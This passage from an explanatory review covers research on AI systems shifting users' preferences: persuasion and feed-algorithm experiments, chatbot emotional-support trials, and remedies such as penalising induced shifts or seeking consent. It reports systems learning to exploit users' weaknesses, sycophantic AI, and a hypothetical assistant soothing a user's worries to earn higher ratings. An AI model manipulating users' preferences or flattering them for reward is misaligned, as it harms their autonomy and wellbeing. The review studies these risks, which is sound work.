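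These effects can fade. In one study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each asked people to donate to a charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Changing someone's opinion on one issue is also different from changing what they want from the system. Recommenders come closer to doing the latter, because people's new choices affect what they see next. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made opinions on some current issues, such as the war in Ukraine, more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable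 effect.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them without it. This makes the change hard to undo, much like the lock-in Carroll and colleagues describe. However, the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take far longer than a few weeks to shift. The algorithm may have changed opinions as a side effect of showing people more engaging posts, and the experiment doesn't show that it gained engagement by changing them.

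#### Preferences for the AI itself

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured a preference that directly affects how much people use a chatbot. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them, mostly at random, to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to the AI also made people who had originally asked for a human more likely to choose an AI.

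An answer given right after a conversation may not last, so the researchers also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. On separate questions, the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics, and the changes differed between groups.

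| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The comparison between groups is better evidence than the overall change, because every participant used ChatGPT and some opinions might have changed anyway. The groups differed at the start, but the analysis adjusted for this. The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed surveys or daily tasks. This is a bigger concern, because people who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to drop out. The trial recorded what people said they would do, not whom they turned to, and it ended after 28 days.

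Other studies that followed people over several sessions suggest something similar. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves over the sessions, whichever version they used. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, in a study of 12 sessions over three weeks.

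Some of this may be discovery rather than a change in what people value. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so they may have learned that they had underestimated it, like Giles and Chan's listener trying a new genre. Carroll and colleagues' model treats both discovery and a change in values as a move to a new preference state. A designer would probably want to respect a discovery, but can't identify one from people's choices alone.

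These experiments show that people's preferences can change, in some cases after five minutes, but none tested whether a system learns to change them because doing so increases its reward. The evidence that training can lead a system to exploit users' weaknesses comes mainly from simulated users, as in Williams and colleagues' work.

### Proposed remedies

#### Penalising shifts

A developer can estimate how people's preferences would have developed without the system and penalise the system for causing them to develop differently. Carroll and others tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). The table shows the average reward when the system trained with full knowledge of how the users' preferences changed.

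| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users held at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users got almost nothing from the unpenalised recommender by their original standards, although they were happier with it at the time. The penalty reduced that satisfaction by about 30%.

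The main objection is that the penalty needs a baseline, and often no neutral one exists. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their later clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as "doing nothing", and admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A penalty on every departure from the baseline would also discourage a tutor from making a student curious about history.

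#### Shortening the horizon

A chatbot trained only on the immediate reaction to each reply is not rewarded for making a user easier to please next month. But it can still flatter the user now, and it may change their preferences by accident, since training this way removes a reward for influence without penalising it. Training this way also makes the system worse at tasks that require planning. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted.

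#### Asking for consent

People could say in advance which influences they welcome. For example, Diana might authorise nudges, and Bob might rule out conspiracy theories. The dynamic-reward model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions and situations. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can also score changes from one preference state to another.

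But consent can change too. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant serves her initial preferences if it treats her first instruction as binding, and her current preferences if it follows the latest one. Asking people for consent after they have some experience has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues' participants knew more about talking to an AI after five minutes of it, but those five minutes were also the influence they would be consenting to.

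### Judging how a preference changed

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can define the best behaviour when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. Later work moves from choosing among a person's past, present and future preferences to judging the process that connects them. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that alignment should regulate how AI systems influence the development of human preferences. *Constructive Alignment* also aims to address which changes are acceptable.

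For Alice, such a standard might allow the assistant to order fast food if she changed her mind after reading accurate information about her health. It might not allow the order if the assistant had soothed her worries because contented users give higher ratings. She could be equally satisfied in both cases, so a developer would need both her rating and a record of what the assistant told her.
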